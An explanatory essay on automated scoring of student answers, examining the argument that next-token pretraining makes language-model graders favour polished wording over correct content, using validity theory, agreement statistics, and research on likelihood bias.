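# Why Next-Token Training May Lead Automated Graders to Reward Surface Form over Evidence of Understanding

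## What automated scoring has to measure

Automated scoring uses software to mark answers that students write in their own words. Essay-scoring programs have long been used in large tests such as the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study, and TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. These programs mostly grade how well a person writes. In short-answer scoring, by contrast, a student writes up to two or three sentences about a story or an experiment, and the mark should depend on whether the content is right, however the student phrased it.

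Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, describes how scoring methods have changed. At first, programmers designed measurements of a text by hand and combined them in a statistical formula. In the 2010s, researchers moved to neural networks that learn their own measurements from essays people have already scored. More recently, they have turned to large language models, which can score from written instructions with few or no scored examples. A language model gets its basic abilities from predicting text, and Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, argues that this makes it a poor judge of what a student understands. The argument depends on the difference between how an answer reads and what it shows about the student.

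### From a written answer to a claim about a student

Suppose a science test for twelve-year-olds includes this question: "A glass of iced water stands on a table on a warm day. After a few minutes, drops of water appear on the outside of the glass. Explain where the drops came from and why they formed there."

The test's designers want to measure a construct, meaning a particular kind of knowledge or skill. Here it is a student's understanding of condensation. Nobody can observe that understanding directly, so the designers write a rubric, a set of rules for scoring answers. Answers to this question score from 0 to 2, with one point for stating that the water came from the air and another for explaining that water vapour turned to liquid when it cooled against the glass.

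One student writes: "the water was alredy in the air as vaper. the glas is cold so it turnd bak in to likwid." Another writes: "The droplets originate from the iced water inside the glass. As the temperature changes, moisture gradually passes through the surface and collects on the exterior."

The misspelled answer deserves 2. The words "in the air as vaper" earn the point for the source of the water, and "the glas is cold so it turnd bak in to likwid" earns the one for the explanation. These words are the construct evidence, the part of the answer that bears on whether the student understands condensation. The fluent answer deserves 0. In it, the water comes from inside the glass, which is the wrong source, and reaches the outside by seeping through, which water cannot do. Words such as "originate", "gradually" and "exterior" make the answer sound like a textbook but add no evidence of understanding.

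Surface form means the properties of a text that can change while its meaning stays the same, including spelling, word choice, sentence structure and polish. Correcting every word of the misspelled answer would leave it worth 2, just as misspelling half the fluent answer would leave it worth 0.

*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper from England's exams regulator Ofqual, describes research in which human markers sometimes matched words on the page against the mark scheme and sometimes had to evaluate what a response meant. A marker could spot "in the air" almost at a glance. "Turnd bak in to likwid" takes more work, because the student never uses the word "condensation" and the marker has to recognise the idea without it. Even a one-word answer can require judgement. If the right answer is "oxygen", as in one of Williamson's examples, an examiner has to decide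 which misspellings to accept and whether to accept the chemical symbol.

Real rubrics are structured much like the invented one. ASAP-SAS is a public set of ten short-answer questions with human-scored answers from school students, released for a competition in 2012. One question asks students to name a trait of a character called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. The rubric, which Hardy reproduces, gives a point for each part but no credit at all if the trait is missing or wrong, so a well-chosen quotation from the story earns nothing by itself.

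A teacher who sees a score of 2 will conclude that the student understands condensation, and may move on to the next topic as a result. Measurement specialists use "validity" to mean how well evidence and theory support such a conclusion, and "construct validity" when the conclusion is about a construct.

### Two threats to validity

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick, a psychologist at the American testing organisation ETS, argued that validity belongs to the meaning of a score, not to the test itself. The same essay score might support a sound conclusion about a student's prose and a poor one about the student's knowledge of history. Messick identified two major threats to construct validity and held that both occur in every assessment.

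Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores caused by something the test isn't meant to measure. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with needlessly hard reading passages, which gives weak readers lower scores than their knowledge deserves. Messick called this construct-irrelevant difficulty. In the condensation question, a grader that took off a point for bad spelling would do the same to the student who wrote "vaper". The opposite is construct-irrelevant easiness, where something irrelevant raises a score, as would happen if a grader gave the fluent answer a point for sounding scientific.

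Construct underrepresentation occurs when a score fails to reflect part of what the designers want to measure. A grader that gave both points to any answer containing the word "condensation" would never check whether the student knew where the water came from, so a student who had memorised the word could get full marks with half the understanding missing. A grader can have both problems at once, and a preference for polish would tend to cause both, because it would let something irrelevant affect the score and reduce the influence of the evidence that should determine it.

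Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the construct. In a spelling test, the misspelling "likwid" is relevant evidence. Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious" and gave an example from mathematics, where skill in communicating ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a broader construct that includes communication. So the complaint that a grader "rewards good writing" means little unless we know what the grade is meant to measure. In the condensation question, the designers want to measure science, and the rubric gives no points for prose.

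### Measuring agreement with human scores

Researchers usually judge a scoring program by comparing its scores with those of human raters. The standard statistic is quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the form used by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, it is

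$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Both give partial credit for near misses. When one rater gives score $i$ and the other gives score $j$ on a scale with $n$ possible scores, the pair earns the weight

$$w_{ij} = 1 - \left(\frac{i-j}{n-1}\right)^2$$

When the possible scores are 0, 1 and 2, identical scores get a weight of 1, scores one point apart get 0.75, and scores two points apart get 0.

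Suppose a teacher and a program both score twenty answers to the condensation question:

| | Program gives 0 | Program gives 1 | Program gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Teacher gives 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Teacher gives 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The two agree exactly on 14 answers (the diagonal from top left to bottom right) and differ by one point on the other 6. Observed agreement is therefore (14 × 1 + 6 × 0.75) / 20, or 0.925.

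Much of that agreement would arise by chance. The totals show that the teacher and the program each gave a quarter of the answers 0, half of them 1 and a quarter 2. If each had assigned scores at random in those proportions, they would have matched on 7.5 answers on average, differed by one point on 10 and by two points on 2.5. Chance agreement is therefore (7.5 × 1 + 10 × 0.75) / 20, or 0.75, and QWK is (0.925 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 0.70.

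Squaring the disagreements has a large effect on QWK. If the totals and the 14 exact matches stayed the same but all six disagreements were two points wide, the program would give 2 to three answers the teacher scored 0, and 0 to three the teacher scored 2. Observed agreement would fall to 0.70, which is below the level expected by chance, and QWK would drop to −0.20.

A QWK of 0.70 is a common pass mark. Doewes and colleagues cite it as the minimum in an established set of criteria for using automated scores alongside human ones. They also found that a program can reach it for reasons that have little to do with the program's quality. In one experiment, they trained a simple scoring formula on essays that two people had each scored. On one essay question, QWK rose from 0.66 to 0.74 when the target was the sum of the two human scores instead of their mean, even though the human scores themselves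 were the same. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, likewise found that QWK can give unstable or misleading results depending on the number of answers, how unevenly the scores are spread and the range of the scale.

### Why high agreement can hide the wrong measurement

A deeper problem is that the program can reach 0.70 without separating a student who understands condensation from one who does not. A better statistic would not fix this. Suppose the misspelled answer and the fluent answer are among the twenty in the table. The teacher gives the misspelled answer 2 and the fluent one 0, but the program gives both 1. These are both one-point disagreements, and the 0.70 already includes them.

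A program could closely match a teacher's scores without measuring any science. In many classrooms, the students who understand the lesson also write longer and tidier answers. A program that counted words and spelling mistakes might then agree with the teacher most of the time, and would go wrong mainly on students who understand the lesson but write poorly, or who write well without understanding it. If the sample included no such students, the program could in principle get a perfect QWK of 1, because the formula uses only the twenty pairs of teacher and program scores.

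Williamson notes that designers of scoring systems may bring a program's marks closer to human marks by adding a feature such as response length, even though length is not part of the construct. High agreement alone therefore shows only that the program predicts human marks, not that it arrives at them for reasons a marker would accept. Messick's definition of irrelevant variance already allowed for this, since it covers variance that is "reliable", meaning consistent, as when a grader consistently measures neatness.

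Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, made a related complaint about a well-publicised 2012 study that claimed programs scored student essays as accurately as human readers. His main objection was that the study never specified what construct the scores were meant to measure. He added that half of the "essays" were one-paragraph responses.

Human scores contain errors too. Uto treats each rater's score as a true score plus random error and shows that even a program that recovered every true score would have a QWK below 1 against human scores. Its maximum QWK is roughly the square root of the human scores' reliability, which is the share of their variation that comes from true scores. In one simulation with a lot of added error on a scale from 0 to 10, two simulated raters agreed with each other at a QWK of only 0.48, while such a program agreed with the average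 of their scores at about 0.80. So a program may agree with human scores better than two humans agree with each other and still have plenty of room to improve.

But the "true score" in this theory is just the average score that a large population of raters would give. If those raters all slightly favor neat sentences, that preference becomes part of the true score, and a program that copies it loses no measured accuracy. Reducing random error among raters does not remove a bias they share.

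Scoring organisations therefore look for evidence beyond agreement. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) want documented links from both the question and the rubric to the construct, along with much other evidence, when a program's scores count. The kinds of evidence available depend partly on how the program works.

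### How language models produce scores

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A common word like "liquid" may be one token, while a misspelling like "likwid" may break into several.

Developers train most language models in two broad stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to follow instructions. In post-training, they train it on examples of instructions and good responses, on people's preferences between responses, and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a high reward. The best-known chatbots have been through both stages.

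In a decoder, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. OpenAI's GPT models are decoders pretrained by next-token prediction, also called autoregressive training. The model learns to assign high values to $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the probability of token $x_t$ given the tokens before it. In an encoder, each token can draw on the whole text. Google trained BERT, the best-known encoder, by hiding some of the words and having the model fill them in from the words on both sides.

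The misspelled answer contains the phrase "so it turnd bak in to likwid". When processing "it", a decoder can use "vaper" and "cold", which come earlier in the answer. An encoder can also use "likwid", which comes later.

Researchers use these models for scoring in three main ways. The simplest is prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt contains the question, the rubric, the student's answer and perhaps a few scored examples, and the model generates a score as text, sometimes after writing out reasons. Much of the appeal is that prompting needs no large collection of scored answers, and the same model can switch from science to history with new instructions. But, as Casabianca and colleagues point out, nothing explicitly ties the model's scores to human ratings unless it has also been trained on them. The model may also give the same answer a different score on another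 day.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on answers that people have already scored, so that it learns to predict their scores. It works with both encoders and decoders. A fine-tuned grader often covers only one question, so a new question may require a new batch of human scores.

A third method uses the language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. A simpler statistical method, such as regression, then learns to combine those numbers into a score that matches the human one. Doewes and colleagues represented each essay in their experiments with 780 numbers, of which 12 were features a person could interpret and 768 came from a relative of BERT. Older scoring engines relied entirely on features that people had designed, such as measures of grammar and organisation, so their makers could at least say what each one was for, but the individual numbers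 in an embedding have no comparable explanation.

Surface form can affect grades in different ways across the three methods. Fine-tuned graders and scoring formulas learn from human scores, so they can pick up the scorers' habits. A prompted grader is not fitted to those scores, so any preference for polished answers must come from its earlier training or its instructions.

### Hardy's argument

Pretraining is where Hardy looks for the cause. Hardy combined published results on the ASAP-SAS questions in a meta-analysis, a statistical study of other studies, and found that decoders on average agreed with human scores less well than encoders did. The explanation Hardy offers is that the decoders' training objective rewards the wrong things for a grader. The paper does not number its reasoning, but it comes apart into four steps:

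1. Next-token training rewards fluency, local coherence and regularities of surface form. A model improves at its task by learning which words usually follow which, and it can go a long way without learning whether a piece of writing shows understanding.

2. What the model learned in order to predict text carries over when someone uses it to judge text. Hardy leaves this step mostly implicit, but suggests that decoders may lean too heavily on misleading word cues. Such a grader might respond to the textbook tone of "gradually passes through the surface" and stumble over "vaper".

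3. Reading in one direction makes the problem worse. Evidence of understanding is often spread across an answer, so that an early phrase makes full sense only in the light of a later one. Hardy argues that encoders suit this kind of reading better, because their training makes them use context on both sides of a word.

4. The resulting grades follow surface form more closely than they should, and evidence of inference and justification less closely. In Hardy's words, autoregressive training "steers models toward surface form, away from the construct validity autoscoring demands".

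## What next-token training rewards

Hardy's argument starts from the training objective, the quantity that developers try to reduce during pretraining. A decoder works through a text one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the penalty at that position, called the loss, depends on the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text of $T$ tokens, the average loss is

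$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The logarithm is the natural one. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1, the loss at that position is 0. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.02 gives about 3.9. Researchers often report perplexity, $e^L$, instead of the mean loss. A mean loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

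### One token among fifty

The formula gives every token equal weight. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) writes the loss in a more general form, with a separate weight for each token, and notes that developers usually set every weight to 1. In its example, from the novel *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the name Melquíades returns after an absence of 10,000 tokens. The model splits the name into four tokens. On the first, "Mel", a model that could use the previous 8,000 tokens had a loss of 4.84, while one that could use the previous 32,000 had a loss of 3.76. On the last, "ades", both had a loss of almost zero. The two tokens have the same weight in the loss, although predicting "Mel" takes some memory of the story and predicting "ades" takes only spelling.

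A large improvement in predicting one token can have little effect on a model's mean loss. Suppose a science website explains condensation in 50 tokens, and a model's mean loss on them is 2.0, for a total of 100. Predicting "air" in "so the water must have come from the air" depends on following the explanation. At first the model gives "air" a probability of about 0.02, for a loss of 4. After more training it gives a probability of about 0.37, for a loss of 1. The total loss falls from 100 to 97, and the mean from 2.0 to 1.94. The model could have achieved the same reduction without following the explanation, by reducing its loss on each of thirty routine tokens by 0.1.

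A marker may care about one token more than all the others. "The water did not come from inside the glass" is true, but without "not" it becomes the misconception in the fluent answer from the condensation question. Suppose the earlier sentences of a 50-token passage justify a probability of 0.8 for "not", but the model gives it only 0.2. Raising the model's probability to 0.8 would lower the mean loss on the passage by about 0.03.

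Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved an extreme version of this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, using models that have to copy out a string of ones and zeros. If a decoder can copy some string correctly at any length, with complete confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly even as its average loss on them approaches zero. They tested this with a string of zeros and the same string with a final 1. As the strings grew longer, the model's predictions for the two became nearly identical, so it was likely to get the final 1 wrong, but the high loss on that one token was averaged over more and more tokens. The training signal from the failed string also shrinks towards zero. The proof concerns strings that grow without limit, so it doesn't quantify the risk in a fifty-token answer.

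### How many tokens depend on distant text

It is hard to count how many tokens in ordinary writing depend on an inference, but researchers who work on long documents have measured how many depend on something much earlier in the text, which is easier.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, had a model predict each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it. In a collection of US government reports, having the full text made little difference for most tokens, and fewer than 10% became more than seven times as probable.

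Fang and colleagues then looked at a test in which a model has to find a number in a long document and give it in a fixed sentence. Perplexity on the number tracked how often the model answered correctly. Perplexity on the rest of the sentence had almost no relation to accuracy, because even a model that never found the number could complete the fixed wording. Across models, ordinary perplexity on the government reports showed no correlation with scores on a set of long-document tasks. When they averaged perplexity over only the tokens that depended on distant text, the correlation was −0.96, with lower perplexity corresponding to higher scores.

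In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict the right next token. For 75–80% of the predictions they sampled from long documents, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. They kept only predictions that the model got right with confidence, so the sample leaves out many of the hardest tokens. They argue that training on such text biases models towards common completions that fit the last few words. In support, they found that raising the probability of tokens favoured by the longer context improved models' answers to questions.

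Distant text helps a little with many tokens and a lot with only a few. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) doubled the amount of text that models could look back on. Between 40% and 55% of tokens became easier to predict, with nouns and adjectives gaining most, while 35–46% became harder. This third count seems to point the other way from the first two because it includes any improvement, however slight, while Fang and colleagues counted only large ones.

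Changing the token weights helps modestly, as expected if equal weighting is part of the problem. Helm and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with extra weight on tokens where long and short contexts gave different predictions. One weighting scheme raised its score on long-document tasks from 44.4 to 46.5 but lowered its score on a broad knowledge test from 63.4 to 60.2. Another scheme raised the long-document score less but did not lower the knowledge score. Longer training also helps. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, found that perplexity on the context-dependent tokens kept falling along a predictable curve as they trained models on more long text. Performance on long-document tasks also improved, with no clear sign of levelling off within the range they tested.

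None of this applies directly to short-answer scoring. A two- or three-sentence answer fits within 96 tokens, although the prompt for a reading question may also include a whole story. Distance is also a poor measure of how much inference a prediction requires. Repeating a character's name after 10,000 tokens takes memory but little reasoning, while inferring where the drops on a glass came from may require only the previous sentence as context.

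Average perplexity is also more informative on short texts. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), models with lower perplexity on short texts consistently do better on short tasks, and the relationship weakens only on long texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures that might predict which styles of written-out reasoning work best for a model. Ordinary perplexity had a correlation of 0.82, while two versions of Fang and colleagues' measure had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62. An average can hide the tokens that matter, but the evidence for this comes mainly from documents far longer than a student's answer.

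### Formal and functional competence

Hardy cites *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* for the idea that the next-token objective rewards surface patterns. In that paper, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is the ability to understand and use language in the world. They judged that the models of the time were surprisingly good at formal competence but uneven at functional competence, which often required special fine-tuning or help from other software.

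The distinction comes from neuroscience, where evidence suggests that the two kinds of competence rely on different brain mechanisms. *Large Language Models* (2023), a review of the debate, gives the example of people with aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by brain damage. Some have trouble with grammar and words but can still solve logic puzzles, compose music and work out what other people are thinking.

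The two condensation answers illustrate this distinction. The fluent answer is written in flawless English but explains condensation incorrectly, while the misspelled answer explains it correctly. A grader needs functional competence to tell which answer is correct, so if next-token training mostly taught formal competence, Hardy's worry would follow.

But formal competence covers much more than surface form. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) includes the meanings of words in it, along with the sounds of a language and the structure of words and sentences. A model with formal competence alone should treat "did not come" and "did come" as opposites and "vapour" and "liquid" as different things. It would lack the knowledge and reasoning needed to judge whether an explanation is right, so it would mark science answers badly, but it would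 not necessarily reward polished writing.

Hardy also points out that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored well enough for college credit on every American Advanced Placement exam except English language and English literature. Hardy attributes the two exceptions to the need to read and respond to ideas in a text. But the results don't fit neatly with a simple split between language and thought, because the science and mathematics exams also require thought.

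The 2023 assessment of functional competence applies to the models of that time. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes AI as surpassing human abilities in fields from mathematics to computer programming, which require reasoning as well as fluent language. Such AI models have had extensive post-training, including reinforcement learning, so their abilities don't show how much they learned from next-token prediction alone.

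### *Embers of Autoregression*

Hardy's other main source for this step, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), includes experiments. It argues that a system shaped by one task will show traces of that task when used for another. It compares this to human back pain, which some biologists attribute partly to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Because a language model's original task is predicting internet text, McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

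One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Anyone who knows the rule can decode a nonsensical sentence as reliably as a sensible one. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped in unlikely words to make them stranger, and then shuffled the words to make them stranger still. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

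GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The model could probably identify individual letters, since it spelled 99.9% of a thousand common words correctly in a separate check. Its mistakes often turned strange text into something more familiar. For example, it decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". With a less common shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

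McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as a piece of text. If a model could decode the cipher perfectly, only one answer would fit, and the second factor would be irrelevant. If its decoding is imperfect, several answers remain possible, and the second factor helps to determine which one it gives. Suppose a rare word fits the letters twice as well as a common one, but the common word is ten times as frequent. The common word is then five times as probable overall. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models carry out this calculation, only that models should behave as if they did.

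They argued that improbable answers are harder for language models to produce than probable ones, but not impossible. They studied only the influence of next-word prediction and left the effects of instruction tuning for later work.

A year later, much the same team tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues report that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but that its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens on improbable messages.

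Task frequency no longer had much effect on accuracy. o1 was right 99.9% of the time when forming acronyms from the second letters of words, which is a rare task, and 100% of the time when using first letters, which is common. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

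Later models have gone far beyond both sets of results, though *CipherBank* (2025) still found that models decoded well-structured text more accurately and tended to fit fragments to plausible language instead of strictly following the rule. The Straits Times reported that by the autumn of 2026, an engineer had taken six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to break the code of an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of the same model writing software to simulate Germany's wartime cipher machine and search for the key, starting from a guess that the message contained the place name Rosenow twice in a row.

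The 13% figure no longer describes what language models can do, but these successes don't test whether improbable answers are still harder for them than probable ones. The 1809 letter described troop positions in ordinary military language, and codebreakers rely on such regularities because they recognize a correct key by the sensible text it produces. In the Enigma case, a program did the decoding, so the model didn't have to predict the message letter by letter. McCoy and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that running Python code was one way around the bias.

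### Why prediction can require understanding

Hardy's first step faces a strong objection. A text records facts, plans and arguments, and someone who understands those can predict the text better than someone who doesn't. For example, a passage might begin, "Mira weighed a glass of iced water, waited until drops had formed on the outside, and weighed it again without wiping it. The weight had gone". "Up" and "down" would be equally fluent as the next word. If the drops came from the air, the glass now carries extra water and the answer is "up". A model that had learned only how scientific prose sounds would have to guess. Next-token training penalises guessing here, so it rewards knowing where the water came from.

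Predicting the next words can also depend on intentions and arguments. If a character in a story has hidden a letter and a friend asks where it is, the likely reply depends on what the character wants the friend to believe. In a proof, the next line depends on what the previous lines established. Some texts contain the grading task. Exam boards publish sample answers with marks and examiners' comments, and judging an answer would help a model predict the mark that follows it.

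There is a mathematical version of this argument. Let $P$ be the true distribution of text, meaning how often each token really follows a given beginning, and let $Q$ be the model's estimate. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\log Q] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

where $H(P)$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they match. So any misunderstanding that makes a model's predictions worse also raises its loss. Helm and colleagues accept this point even though they argue for unequal weights: with unlimited data, they write, equal weights are preferable because the true distribution then gives the lowest loss.

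In the 50-token example, a model that has learned a stock phrase so well that its loss on each word is 0.02 can gain almost nothing by perfecting those words. A token with a loss of 4 leaves far more room for improvement. As training exhausts the easy gains, more of the remaining possible improvement is on tokens that depend on knowledge and inference.

Some research suggests that models learn things the text never states. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2025) reports that language models encode a document's mixture of topics, in both artificial and natural text. Writers rarely state that mixture, but it helps to predict their words. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an online essay, cites evidence that small networks of the same general type can learn fully general methods for certain kinds of addition instead of memorising sums. The essay accepts that models often rely on memory and shallow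 patterns, and disputes only the claim that they always do.

These findings do not show that a model can judge a student's explanation. Both condensation answers are on the same topic, but only one is right. The formula guarantees success only for a model that matches the true distribution, which no real model does. Two models with almost the same average loss can still differ on rare cases, such as a "not" that determines whether an answer is right.

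Even a perfect predictor would predict what people write, which is not always true. A good prediction after "Many children think that the drops" might be the mistaken explanation "leaked through the glass". If the teachers whose marks appear online tend to favour tidy answers, a model that predicts their marks perfectly will favour tidy answers too.

### Three claims about the objective

Hardy's conclusion that autoregressive training steers models toward surface form could rest on any of three claims about meaning. Each claim requires different evidence and leads to different predictions about graders.

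The next-token objective does reward getting the meaning right, so the boldest claim, that it ignores meaning, is false. In the passage about Mira's glass, a model that knows where the drops came from will have a lower loss than one that doesn't. If the claim were true, no amount of further pretraining would help a model tell a correct explanation from a fluent mistake.

A weaker claim is that models learn meaning later, or less reliably, than surface patterns. This is plausible because the loss is averaged over tokens, so learning common phrases reduces it quickly, while any particular inference appears rarely. Qiao and colleagues' work on long documents is consistent with this claim, since their models kept getting better at context-dependent tokens with more training. If the claim is right, graders should be weakest when they are built on small or lightly trained models, and should improve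 as models do. They should also be weakest on answers unlike anything in the training data, which may include a child's invented spellings.

The remaining claim is that training leaves a bias toward probable text, which could be true even of a model that understands condensation well. For example, o1 could decode ciphers, but did so less accurately when the message was improbable. A grader with this bias might score two answers with the same meaning differently because one is worded more predictably, and could keep doing so even as its overall accuracy rose.

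*Embers of Autoregression* is the best evidence for a bias of this kind, but its strongest results concern text that a model produces. A grader's input includes the student's answer, while its output may be a single digit. McCoy and colleagues also tested the effect of input probability by asking models to encode sentences instead of decoding them. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of the probable sentences and 11% of the improbable ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The researchers had predicted that input probability would matter less than output probability. They reasoned that output probability influences a model whenever the correct output is uncertain, whereas an unusual input causes trouble only when the task depends on experience with that particular text. A preference for probable text would lower a misspelled answer's mark only if the improbability of the student's text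 affected the probability of the score.

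## How likelihood can enter a grade

The probability of an answer and the probability of its score are different quantities. A decoder reading the misspelled condensation answer can compute $p(a \mid r)$, the probability of the answer $a$ given the question and rubric $r$. To grade the answer, it computes $p(s \mid r, a)$, the probability of each score $s$ given the rubric and the answer. Multiplied together, they give the probability of seeing that answer with that score:

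$$p(a, s \mid r) = p(a \mid r)\, p(s \mid r, a)$$

Suppose a model gives the fluent answer a probability of $10^{-30}$ and the misspelled one $10^{-70}$. The misspelled answer is far less likely, but its probability is the same whether the score that follows is 0, 1 or 2, so it cancels out when the model compares the three scores. The model could still give the misspelled answer a 90% chance of scoring 2 and the fluent one a 90% chance of scoring 0. Similarly, a teacher who has never seen anyone write "likwid" can be surprised by it and still mark the answer right.

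The second step in Hardy's argument, from predicting text to judging it, therefore needs its own evidence. Likelihood could affect a grade in at least two ways. A model might misinterpret improbable text, such as "turnd bak in to likwid". Its grades would then be less accurate, but the errors could go in either direction, and a badly spelled wrong answer might be marked correct. Or the model might have learned teachers' preference for tidy answers, in which case it would mark a misspelled answer down and a fluent one up even if it interpreted both correctly.

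### Scores made from probabilities

Some scoring methods use the probability of a text directly in its score. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, describe one that treats the probability a model gives to particular tokens as a measure of quality. If those tokens are the words of the answer, the misspelled answer scores lower than the fluent one by design, because every odd spelling lowers the probability of the text. Hardy's second step needs no further proof for a grader of this kind.

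Most model graders state a score instead. A common refinement averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the scores 0, 1 and 2, the expected score is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6, or 1.5. These are the probabilities of the score tokens, not of the student's words. Researchers have to measure whether the likelihood of the student's words also affects such a score.

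### The first measurement of likelihood bias

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, defined likelihood bias as a model grader's tendency, compared with human raters, to overrate probable text and underrate improbable text. For each text, they computed the log-probability that a model gave it. They then subtracted the human score from the model's score, after rescaling the two sets of scores to the same mean and range. Their BiasScore is the correlation between these two quantities:

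$$\text{BiasScore} = \rho\big(\log P(\text{text} \mid \text{input}),\ \text{model score} - \text{human score}\big)$$

$\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a model scores both condensation answers 1, underrating the improbable, misspelled answer by a point and overrating the probable, fluent one by a point. If most answers followed this pattern, the BiasScore would be close to 1. Ohi and colleagues point out that a grader that gave scores at random could get a BiasScore of 0, so a 0 is not by itself a sign of quality.

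They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on two tasks with existing human scores. In the first, called data-to-text, a system turns database records into English sentences, and human judges had rated the results on five criteria. Both models showed the bias on all five:

| Criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.24 |
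| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All criteria together | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The second task was correcting grammatical errors, where the overall BiasScores were 0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for Llama 2.

A judge can rate fluency by looking at the sentence alone, and a fluent sentence is usually a probable one, so a preference for probable text does limited harm. To rate data coverage, the judge has to compare the sentence with the record and check that nothing is missing. Scoring the condensation question is more like rating data coverage, because the grader has to compare the answer with the rubric and with the facts about water vapour. Ohi and colleagues found larger biases on relevance and data coverage than on fluency, which suggests that likelihood would do the most harm in content scoring.

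The results don't fit that summary exactly, though. For GPT-3.5, text structure, which depends only on the sentence, has the same BiasScore as correctness. The highest BiasScore overall, 0.46, was for grammar in the error-correction task, which Ohi and colleagues left out of the comparison.

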